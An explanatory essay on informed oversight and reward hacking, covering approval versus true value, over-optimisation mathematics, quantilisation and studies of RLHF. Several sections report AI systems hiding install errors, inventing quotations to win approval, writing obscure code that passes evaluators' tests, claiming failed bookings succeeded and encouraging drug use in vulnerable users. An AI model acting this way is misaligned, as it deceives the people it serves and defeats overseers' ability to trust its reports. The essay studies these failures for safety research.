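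According to a comment on the Arbital entry, these cases differ. For the Sudoku, the system can give the evaluator the complete grid, and the evaluator only has to check nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. For the string that should equal O(111x), the system can give x, and the evaluator can confirm it with one calculation. Providing such a proof helps a system win approval, so a developer can simply reward it for doing so.

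No short proof of this kind exists for the clean picture. Anyone who knows how to extract a hidden message can prove that it is there, but proving that a picture has no hidden message requires ruling out every way of hiding one. Similarly, proving that a string avoids O(111x) requires ruling out every short x. If "short" means 100 binary digits, the evaluator would have about 10³⁰ inputs to try, which would take a computer testing a billion billion of them every second about 40,000 years. A single value of x would prove the string bad, but the system that knows x loses approval by revealing it.

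| Answer | Good if | Short proof available |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku grid | someone can complete it | of quality: the complete grid |
| A string | it equals O(111x) for some x | of quality: x |
| A picture of a cat | it has no hidden message | of badness: the message and how to extract it |
| A string | it doesn't equal O(111x) for any short x | of badness: x |
| A painting | it is original | of badness: the painting it copies |

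An honest system would generate the last string at random. The chance of hitting a bad string by accident is negligible, so the evaluator would be satisfied if the system could prove that it had used a random process. According to Arbital, this solution probably doesn't carry over to very different problems. It is hard to see an equivalent for a water plan.

Most real answers have arguments for and against them, as the comment on Arbital also says, and the arguments against are the hard ones to obtain. Plan A comes with a convincing proof that it saves money. Claiming that it is safe looks more like claiming that a picture has no hidden message, because a new chemical can do damage in many ways and the official would have to rule out each one. One page about the old pipes would be enough to show that the plan is bad. A later section covers whether explanations or independent critics can produce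 that page.

### Hidden properties and delayed consequences

The lead in the water involves both a hidden property of the answer and a delayed consequence, which can occur separately. The hidden property is the chemical's corrosiveness, which a chemist could measure the same day the official reads the plan. The delayed consequence is the lead reaching the taps two years later.

Delayed harm does not always mislead people, since an official who knew about the pipes would mark the plan down before any lead appeared. A harmful property can also stay hidden when the harm is immediate. If the system had put another city's confidential figures into Plan A, publishing the plan would cause harm immediately.

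The distinction matters when a developer considers rewarding outcomes. Waiting can reveal the lead, but it won't reveal that a painting was copied if nobody ever comes across the original.

It also matters who could have foreseen the harm. Suppose the system's training data included a survey of the old pipes. The system then predicts a true value close to 1 and an approval of 9 for Plan A, and 7 on both for Plan B. The condition fails, and a system that predicts approval accurately will propose Plan A even though it has evidence that the plan will poison people.

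If the system knows no more than the official, its own estimate of Plan A may also be about 9. The condition is then met, but the pipes still corrode. Informed oversight could not have prevented this accident, because the system had no extra knowledge to share. It protects the city only from harm that the system could foresee and the official could not.

The system doesn't have to lie to do this, since every sentence in Plan A can be true. The essay *how to solve deception and still fail* argues that even if researchers built AI systems that don't try to deceive people, such a system could learn from a great deal of human feedback and still produce a bad plan that people approve of and that isn't deceptive in the narrow sense. For the water plan, the official would need a system that volunteers the relevant facts, because a ban on false statements would change nothing.

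### Is it riskier to approve a system's idea than your own?

In a discussion of informed oversight, Wei Dai first asked Christiano why an overseer shouldn't, as a precaution, give a low rating to any action whose reason they can't understand. He then asked why an AI system's ideas should be any worse than the bad ideas people often come up with and adopt themselves.

Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejects everything she doesn't understand will never benefit from those actions, while less careful developers will. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he described an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that people can't understand. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or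 refuse and lose a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

He also doubted that "only accept actions we understand" is a clear rule. Any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that she doesn't, so she can't simply classify actions as understood or not. For example, the water official understands Plan A except for its effect on the pipes.

Dai then proposed that the overseer ask herself how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve of an action without foreseeing its bad consequences, but surely the same would happen if she made all the decisions.

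Christiano replied that a person who makes sophisticated decisions herself understands why they work, with two exceptions. She might find a great action by luck, but then she might equally be unlucky. Or she might run a very powerful search, which he agreed would be dangerous for the same reason that the AI system is.

The more plans a system considers, the more likely it is to find some with a hidden danger. Suppose that one water plan in 1,000 saves a lot of money by creating a danger that the official won't notice. If she thinks of five plans herself, there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one is like this. A system that considers 10,000 plans will find about ten. Because these plans are cheap and their danger is hidden, they will tend to be near the top when the system ranks the plans by expected approval.

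Dai asked for a story in which a system understands more than its overseer and uses that understanding to cause trouble. Christiano described someone who wants an AI to protect him from attack and gives it a high reward whenever it looks as if no attack has happened. The AI searches for actions that will lead him to conclude he is safe. It disables his means of detecting attacks instead of stopping them. An AI tasked with acquiring resources could likewise convince its owner that he has resources he doesn't have.

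Dai was not convinced that this separates AI systems from people. Someone protecting a network might try one measure after another and use a faulty detector to see which ones work. If one measure happens to make the detector miss attacks, he will conclude that it works and use it everywhere, making the same mistake with no AI involved. Christiano had already accepted that "it worked before" is too useful a kind of reasoning to give up, and that relying on it brings back the risk.

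Christiano's answer still holds after this exchange, but in a narrower form. How an idea was selected matters much more than who had it. If someone worked out an idea from an understanding of pipes, that gives some assurance that pipes won't be the problem. But if a process selected an idea because it passes a certain check, passing that check again is little evidence about anything the check leaves out. People also select ideas this way, but usually from far fewer candidates.

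A system can win approval and still do harm without any bad intention. One participant in the discussion imagined an agent searching for plans that serve a malicious purpose and also look good to the overseer. A reply pointed out that training on approval would tend to remove the malicious purpose, since an agent that aimed only to look good would score higher. But an agent heavily optimised for looking good would still find the flaws in the overseer's judgement.

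Dai has also pointed out that the search can happen in training rather than in the system's own reasoning. Training might favour a line of thought that has nothing to do with the overseer but happens to trigger an error in her judgement. She would then find no sign of a plot if she read the system's thoughts.

### What happens when evaluators see only part of the picture?

In 2017, people judging a simulated robot hand thought it was grasping a ball when it only appeared to be. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mention this as an early case of a general problem, and they work out mathematically what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does when evaluators see only part of what happens.

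In their model, the evaluator sees some observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. Her score is the average true value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. RLHF then trains the system to produce whatever leads to observations with a high score. The evaluator overestimates when her score is above the true value and underestimates when it is below. Averaged over everything the system does, this gives:

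approval = true value + overestimation − underestimation

This equation shows why approval goes wrong in two ways. Suppose the system that earns the most approval has lower true value than the best system, which earns less approval. Then people must overestimate the most approved system more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation, which means making results look better than they are. They call reduced underestimation overjustification, where the system gives up true value to avoid looking worse than it is. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model.

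The researchers use a definition from philosophy, in which deception means systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Training can produce this behavior without any plan to mislead, so calling a system "deceptive" here doesn't imply that it intends anything.

One example is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. After installing a graphics driver, it can try to install a second package, CUDA, and let any error appear in the log, try with a command that hides errors, or skip the package. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

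Suppose success is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6 and skipping 0. In the first case below, the installation succeeds half the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and an evaluator who sees a silent log puts that chance at 90%.

| Action | Case 1: true value | Case 1: approval | Case 2: true value | Case 2: approval |
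|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, show errors | **3** | 3 | −2.6 | **−2.6** |
| Attempt, hide errors | 2 | **3.5** | −4.4 | −3.9 |
| Skip | 0 | −3 | **0** | −5.4 |

In the first case, hiding errors wins the most approval, although showing them is better for the user. The evaluator gives a hidden failure a score of −3 when the correct score is −6. Raising the score by hiding errors is called deceptive inflation, and with these values it wins more approval as long as she believes the chance of a hidden failure is below two-thirds.

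In the second case, which illustrates overjustification, the best choice is to do nothing. But the evaluator is so suspicious that skipping looks terrible, so the assistant makes an attempt that is bound to fail and leaves the errors visible to show that it isn't hiding anything. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated systems with these two pairs of probabilities, the systems made the same choices as the assistant in the two cases.

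In a second example, the task is to install NumPy, a package that leaves no message in the log when installation succeeds. When a simulated evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant success, the resulting system skipped the installation and got credit for it anyway. When the evaluator was only 10% sure, the system filled the log with details that the user didn't want to read. The ordinary installation would have been best in both cases. So a developer can't fix the problem just by telling evaluators to be more suspicious, because too much suspicion also leads to a worse result. Lang and colleagues compare the system that fills the log to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving that she has worked hard and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

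One side result fits closely with the condition for safe approval. If the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, her approval would equal true value on average, even if she saw nothing. She could work out how often the system hides failures and score it accordingly. The errors in her approval come as much from not knowing how the system behaves as from gaps in the log.

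Lang and colleagues also tried telling the training software what the simulated evaluator believed, so that it could correct for her mistakes. The standard method had failed in all four settings they tested. The corrected method found the best action in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the system kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages, so the feedback can't show whether the user values those two cases differently.

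The correction would be much harder with real evaluators, because someone would have to know what each of them believes about everything they can't see. The simulations are tiny, and the model has one evaluator with fixed preferences whose choices follow a simple formula. The researchers consider that formula an optimistic assumption. The model also assumes that what the evaluator observes doesn't depend on anything the system tells them, but a real chatbot often writes the report on its own work.

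### An experiment with real evaluators

Simulated evaluators have exactly the weaknesses that researchers give them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF leads real people to approve wrong answers, using two tasks with independently verifiable answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a program. The program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

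The team trained the models using three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, there weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model. The team noticed that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the set.

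They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run the code. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts, and none of them knew whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF. Each comparison used 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
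|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. After the model was trained with the specialised reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

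Carelessness among the evaluators doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading experiments and for 90% of the students. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the models persuaded people. Before RLHF, the reading model often argued badly for wrong answers, sometimes switching from one answer to the other partway through. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, its reasoning mistakes were less obvious, and it supported wrong answers with selected quotations or invented evidence. For a question about open-access journals, it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

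The trained programming model's wrong programs were harder to read than the untrained model's, with fewer separate parts and more complicated logic. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first. The students couldn't follow the code, so they relied on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests and was easier to recognize as wrong.

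This is evidence about R(a) − V(a), the evaluator's own mistakes, which is one of the two errors described at the beginning. The team trained the models on automatic rewards, but approval from real people, measured afterward, also rose. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

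The programming result is less surprising than the reading result, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests trains it fairly directly to pass the kind of check the students used. The team defends the reward by showing that it correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Still, the reward is cruder than most developers would choose.

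The time limits also matter. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, so readers with three minutes had to judge arguments about a text they could only skim. Wen and colleagues note that many Chatbot Arena users spend only about a minute on an answer, so three minutes isn't unrealistic for much of the feedback that companies collect. But the experiment doesn't show how evaluators with an hour, or with more expertise, would have done, and the team acknowledges that it didn't study differences in evaluators' ability.

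Finally, the models were small, Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder with 7 billion parameters each, and far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers to these questions, which leaves less for evaluators to miss, but its remaining mistakes may come with much more convincing arguments. The figures in the table could therefore be too high or too low for a stronger model.

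The team tried one automatic safeguard, a detector that examines a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar detector to find deliberately planted flaws in a model's programs almost perfectly. On the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF, the team's detector did little better than guessing.

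## Why does stronger optimisation widen the gap between approval and value?

Suppose five water plans are equally good, and the official's scores for them are off by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 points. Her errors average zero, but a system that proposes the plan with the highest score will always propose the one she overrates by 2 points. To see what this does in general, we can write approval as true value plus error:

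R(a) = V(a) + e(a)

An answer can get a high score because it is good, because the evaluator overrates it, or for both reasons. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore selects for overrating as well as for value, and does so more strongly when there are more candidates.

This can be fairly harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where value and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution, and the error averages zero. If an answer's approval is r points above average, its true value is above average by an expected

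r × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

If value has a variance of 4 and error has a variance of 1, an answer that scores 5 points above average is on average 4 points better, and one that scores 10 points above average is 8 points better. Stronger optimisation therefore widens the gap between score and value from 1 point to 2, but it still helps, because the higher-scoring answer is better on average.

### The best of n answers

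With other kinds of error, stronger optimisation makes the results worse. The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n, the standard method that Rho and Lee modified, in which the system uses the most approved of n answers. In an invented example, approval equals true value for 99.9% of candidate answers, and both are spread evenly from 0 to 9. The other 0.1% have an approval of 10 and a true value of −100.

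The chance that none of the n answers is harmful is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of them then has an expected value of 9n/(n + 1). Otherwise the system picks a harmful one. So the expected value is

0.999ⁿ × 9n/(n + 1) − 100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

| Answers written (n) | Chance of a harmful choice | Expected approval | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.0 | −1.5 |
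| 1,000 | 63% | 9.6 | −60 |

True value peaks at n = 8, and from n = 42 onwards the system does worse than it would by picking an answer at random. A developer who watches only approval will still see steady improvement.

Testing the evaluator on ordinary answers probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Her score is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000, so a check of 100 random answers would find nothing wrong about 90% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors confined to the top fraction d of answers have little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/d. Here 1/d is 1,000, but the harm is so great that it already outweighs the benefits at n = 100, where its chance is 9.5%. The paper also notes that at n = 64 about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% by score, while the usual tests of reward models average over all answers.

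### How rare are very large errors?

Whether value eventually falls depends partly on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger. If the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, huge ones are so improbable that a very high score usually also requires a good answer. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In that case, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error, and the answer may be no better than average.

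Gui and colleagues work out what happens to best-of-n as n grows without limit, assuming that true value has a maximum and a minimum:

| Error | True value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of value | rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (an exponential tail), independent of value | rises, then levels off above average |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of value | returns to that of a random answer |
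| Normal, but with the largest spread on bad answers | can end below that of a random answer |

The errors in the example with the harmful 0.1% have no heavy tail, since none exceeds 110. The example goes wrong because all the errors fall on the worst answers, so it most resembles the last row.

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a system for moving far from the model it started as. They usually measure this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each answer. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.19 for the better of two answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed. A system can then earn as much reward as you like while staying as close as you like to the original model and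 being no more useful.

Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³, so the chance of an error above 1,000 is one in a billion. If training raises that chance to 1%, the average reward rises by about 10 or more, while the KL divergence is only about 0.15, which is less than the divergence from picking the better of two answers. If the chance of exceeding x were e⁻ˣ instead, raising the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 10.

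Kwa and colleagues prove that such systems exist but accept that training might not find them. They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked light-tailed in most of the tests and ambiguous in one, and a search for text with extreme rewards found nothing that would make the trick worthwhile.

Light tails are only reassuring if the error is also independent of value. It isn't enough for the evaluator to be right on average about answers of every quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the evaluator misjudges only middling answers. Its errors average zero but vary more than true value does, so the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors in their favour. As the approval threshold rises, the expected value of an answer that passes returns to the average.

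### When the score leaves something out

Hidden harm often involves something the score doesn't measure. Suppose that saving x million dollars on water treatment does x²/10 million dollars of damage to a city's pipes, and the score counts only the saving. The true value is x − x²/10 million dollars. Saving 5 million is worth 2.5 million to the city, saving 10 million is worth nothing, and saving 20 million leaves the city 20 million worse off.

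*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model of this situation. A person cares about several quantities, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine maximises a fixed score that counts only some of them. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same thing eventually happens whichever two quantities they reward.

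They prove that value falls below any level you name if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains. The first condition holds, for example, when each further gain in a quantity matters less and takes more resources, as with the savings on water. The theorem also assumes that the score never changes and that the machine optimises it to the limit, so the result doesn't follow if the machine stops early.

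Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two ways to avoid losing value. If the machine keeps every omitted quantity at its present level, any gain in a suitably chosen score is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange when the omitted quantities are many and unknown. Alternatively, a person can keep replacing the score with one that counts whatever currently matters most. That works if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the updates and never sacrifices an omitted quantity without gaining anything. Without that last assumption, only switching the machine off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss.

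In the model, the person can see the state of the world at each update, but the water official can't see the lead at each update because it appears too late.

### When can a score be gamed?

It would be useful to know in advance whether a score is safe to optimise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a score hackable if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order to their true value. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner cares equally about all three. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Counting both the attic and the bedroom makes the score unhackable, because it then never ranks one clean room above two.

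Small changes in what the owner wants can make a score hackable. Suppose the robot gets one point for each room it cleans. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this score is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the score wrongly ranks cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen.

The robot in this example has only eight options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can also choose at random, with any probabilities, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as true value does, or if the score or true value rates all behaviour as equally good.

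Suppose a system can toss a weighted coin to choose between the best and the worst behaviour. A third behaviour has the same approval as a 40% chance of the best, but the same true value as a 60% chance of it. Tossing a coin with a 50% chance of the best then has higher approval than the third behaviour but lower true value, so the approval score is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must match for every behaviour, which means that the score and true value rank everything identically.

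Almost no real score will meet this standard. But a score counts as hackable even if the misranked behaviours are almost equally good, or if training would never find them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable score is far from certain to be hacked in practice. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of safety, but it doesn't estimate how much value a particular training run will lose.

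### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure the loss, researchers need to know the true value of many thousands of answers, and asking people would be too expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of human evaluators, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, optimised a system against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

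The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, the gold score for best-of-n follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a similar formula, d(α − β log d).

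Using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger system gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping optimisation early.

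Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers that differ from those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiment measures only the reward model's error in predicting its evaluator's judgements. The evaluator's own mistakes are an additional source of error.

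More recent experiments use larger gold models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used one with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per request. They asked how far it pays to optimise with a given amount of data, and derived an upper limit on the gain in true value:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

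Here σ is the spread of true value among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the original system can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, n should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

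More data raises the limit only slowly. If M is large, squaring the number of comparisons raises it by about 41%. In the experiments, the peak gain followed this pattern closely as the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, even when random noise reversed a third of the judgements. For the smallest reward model, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The researchers did not test the formula with human judgements or by training a system.

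Over-optimisation is not limited to the kind of reward model Gao and colleagues used:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rubrics. A system trained on medical questions improved on a separate medical benchmark until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. Its benchmark score then declined, while the score from its training rubrics went on rising to 72%. On science questions, the score on the separate benchmark fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.
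- According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), direct preference optimisation and similar methods deteriorate in much the same way, even without a reward model. Retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

Some newer reward models hold up better under stronger optimisation. *APLOT* (2025) used a gold model with 27 billion parameters and reports that the gold score of the answers its reward model picked rose steadily over the whole range tested. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models at up to n = 405. The standard model gave its chosen answers the highest scores, but the gold model gave those answers the lowest. A modified version of the standard model performed best.

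These results come from the designers of the new models, and a curve that rises up to n = 405 could still turn down at n = 4,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can rule out a later decline. In their tests on existing data, with 32 answers per request, clear declines were rare and occurred only in programming tasks. They also caused a decline by hiding the question from a reward model for mathematics. The share of correct answers peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The same model showed no clear decline when it was given the question.

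So over-optimisation is not inevitable at the levels of optimisation developers commonly use, and better reward models can postpone it. But these experiments can't show how often harms get through because both the gold model and the people behind it miss them.

### Is the problem approximation or generalisation?

Every score is somewhat inaccurate, but only some inaccuracies are dangerous. In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the danger comes from wrong generalisation, not from approximation. In his view, small errors throughout an estimate are harmless, but a large error in any part of it is not.

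The harmless case has a short proof. Suppose approval is never more than ε away from true value. Let a be the answer with the highest approval and b the answer with the highest true value. Then

V(a) ≥ R(a) − ε ≥ R(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

If no score is off by more than half a point, the chosen answer is at most one point worse than the best, however many answers the system considers. In the best-of-n example, the average error is only 0.11 points because errors of 110 points are so rare. The example still ends in disaster because the one-point guarantee depends on limiting the largest error, not the average.

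Wentworth allows for exceptions, such as errors about answers that are bad and also look bad. If the harmful answers in the example had an approval of 0 instead of 10, the scores would still be wrong by 100 points, but best-of-n would almost never choose them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this by analysing different patterns of error. When the errors affect answers that get high rewards, results may look acceptable under mild optimisation and then collapse as optimisation gets stronger.

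The other participant in the dialogue objects that people have the same trouble with ordinary approximations. At 20, he decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light books. He wouldn't call this a failure to generalise to an exotic case, since light books are familiar. This is a fair objection to the word "generalisation". But his measure was also badly wrong about some of the books he could choose, so it fits the distinction between small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere.

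Which precautions work depends partly on which answers the score gets most wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed scores with the same largest error, 0.9. The first overrates answers that are rare at first. Optimising this score raises true value from 0.31 to about 0.67, but further optimisation lowers true value to about 0.40. A more restricted method ends at 0.60. The second score overrates a common answer, and even the restricted method can then end with a true value of about 0.04 and an approval of 0.87.

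Small errors can also add up when a system earns reward at every step of a long task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal worth M, but then spends a very long time in a state that earns little. The training reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage. If M is 100 and each trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step and waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5, so the agent waits there forever. The error is small at each step but enormous over the whole task, so Wentworth's claim still holds if we apply it to total reward. A developer who checks one step at a time could miss the problem.

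### Quantilisation: choosing from the top fraction

A developer who can't find the large errors can optimise less instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals for limiting a system's optimisation power. One is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The system picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the answers an ordinary model or a person would give, instead of taking the answer with the highest approval.

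Picking at random from the top fraction q of answers limits the risk because it makes any answer at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q = 10%, a harmful answer becomes at most ten times as likely. Expected harm also grows at most tenfold, even if the harm takes a form nobody has thought of.

In the best-of-n example, the results depend on q as follows:

| Top fraction (q) | Chance of harm | Expected true value |
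|---|---|---|
| 100% (a random answer) | 0.1% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 1% | 7.5 |
| 1% | 10% | −1.9 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −100 |

Quantilisation at q = 10% does slightly better than best-of-n does at its peak. But a developer who chose 1% would lose all of that gain, and choosing q well requires some idea of how common and how severe the hidden harm is. As q shrinks towards zero, quantilisation turns back into maximisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of value and have a much heavier tail than value does, then as the approval threshold rises, picking at random from the answers above it ends up no better than picking at random from all answers.

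The method also lowers performance. If the example contained no harmful answers, the top 10% would average 8.55, while the maximum would approach 9. The loss is much greater when excellent answers are rare. If only one answer in a million proves a difficult theorem, a system with q = 10% will find a proof at most once in 100,000 attempts on average.

Quantilisation also depends on a safe base distribution. If 2% of ordinary answers are harmful and get the top scores, q = 10% raises the chance of harm to 20%. Plan A might be such a case, because many human engineers would also propose the cheaper chemical without thinking of the old pipes. Even a small risk accumulates if the system makes many decisions. If each decision has a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful choice in 100 independent decisions is about 63%, the same as for taking the best of 1,000 answers once.

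## What if an answer changes the person who judges it?

Best-of-n and quantilisation both treat the evaluator's scores as fixed. They allow for her misjudging an answer, but not for the answer changing how she judges, as happens with real evaluators. An answer can get a higher score by being better, by looking better, or by altering the evaluator or the record of her decision. If the introduction to Plan A convinces the water official that the system's plans don't need checking, she will score Plan A higher, and probably the next plan as well.

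*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied he is. Training the assistant on his replies could favour behaviour that makes him easier to please, such as simplifying his tastes or getting him into the habit of giving high ratings.

If an answer changes the evaluator's standards, its true value V(a) becomes ambiguous, because V(a) depends on his standards and he had different ones before and after the answer. If we use the earlier ones, a system can't improve its results by lowering his standards. But an answer then gets no credit for changing them with a good argument.

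### Training on users' thumbs up and thumbs down

Companies have a reason to train on user feedback because it costs them nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested what such training might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They trained it using the best-rated conversations as positive examples and the worst-rated as negative ones, then repeated the process with the updated model until ratings stopped rising.

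They built four settings in which harmful behaviour could earn a good rating:

| Setting | Why harm can earn approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | The user wants support for a harmful urge | Encourage it, in one case telling a chef who had overdosed before to take heroin |
| Booking assistance | The user can't see that the booking system failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
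| Advice on a risky choice | The user enjoys the risky choice and rates later messages more highly | Play down the danger, in one case of skipping a transplant drug |
| Political questions | The user likes agreement | Agree strongly, even about political violence |

The advice setting is the clearest case of a model changing the person who judges it. The user starts out undecided, and the model's message makes him more likely to skip the drug. He then feels liberated, and his good mood raises the ratings for the rest of the conversation. In the booking setting, the model mostly exploits what the user can't see, like the assistant that hid errors in a log.

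Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved almost entirely well in three of the four settings. (It already gave some bad advice on risky choices.)

In a second experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with notes about the user, which described some users as gullible and others as independent.

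Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and harmful encouragement raises their ratings by 5 points but lowers everyone else's by 5 points. Giving it to everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 5 = −4.8 points, while giving it only to vulnerable users raises the average by 0.1 points. Reliable clues about who is vulnerable therefore remove the protection that the other users' ratings would otherwise provide.

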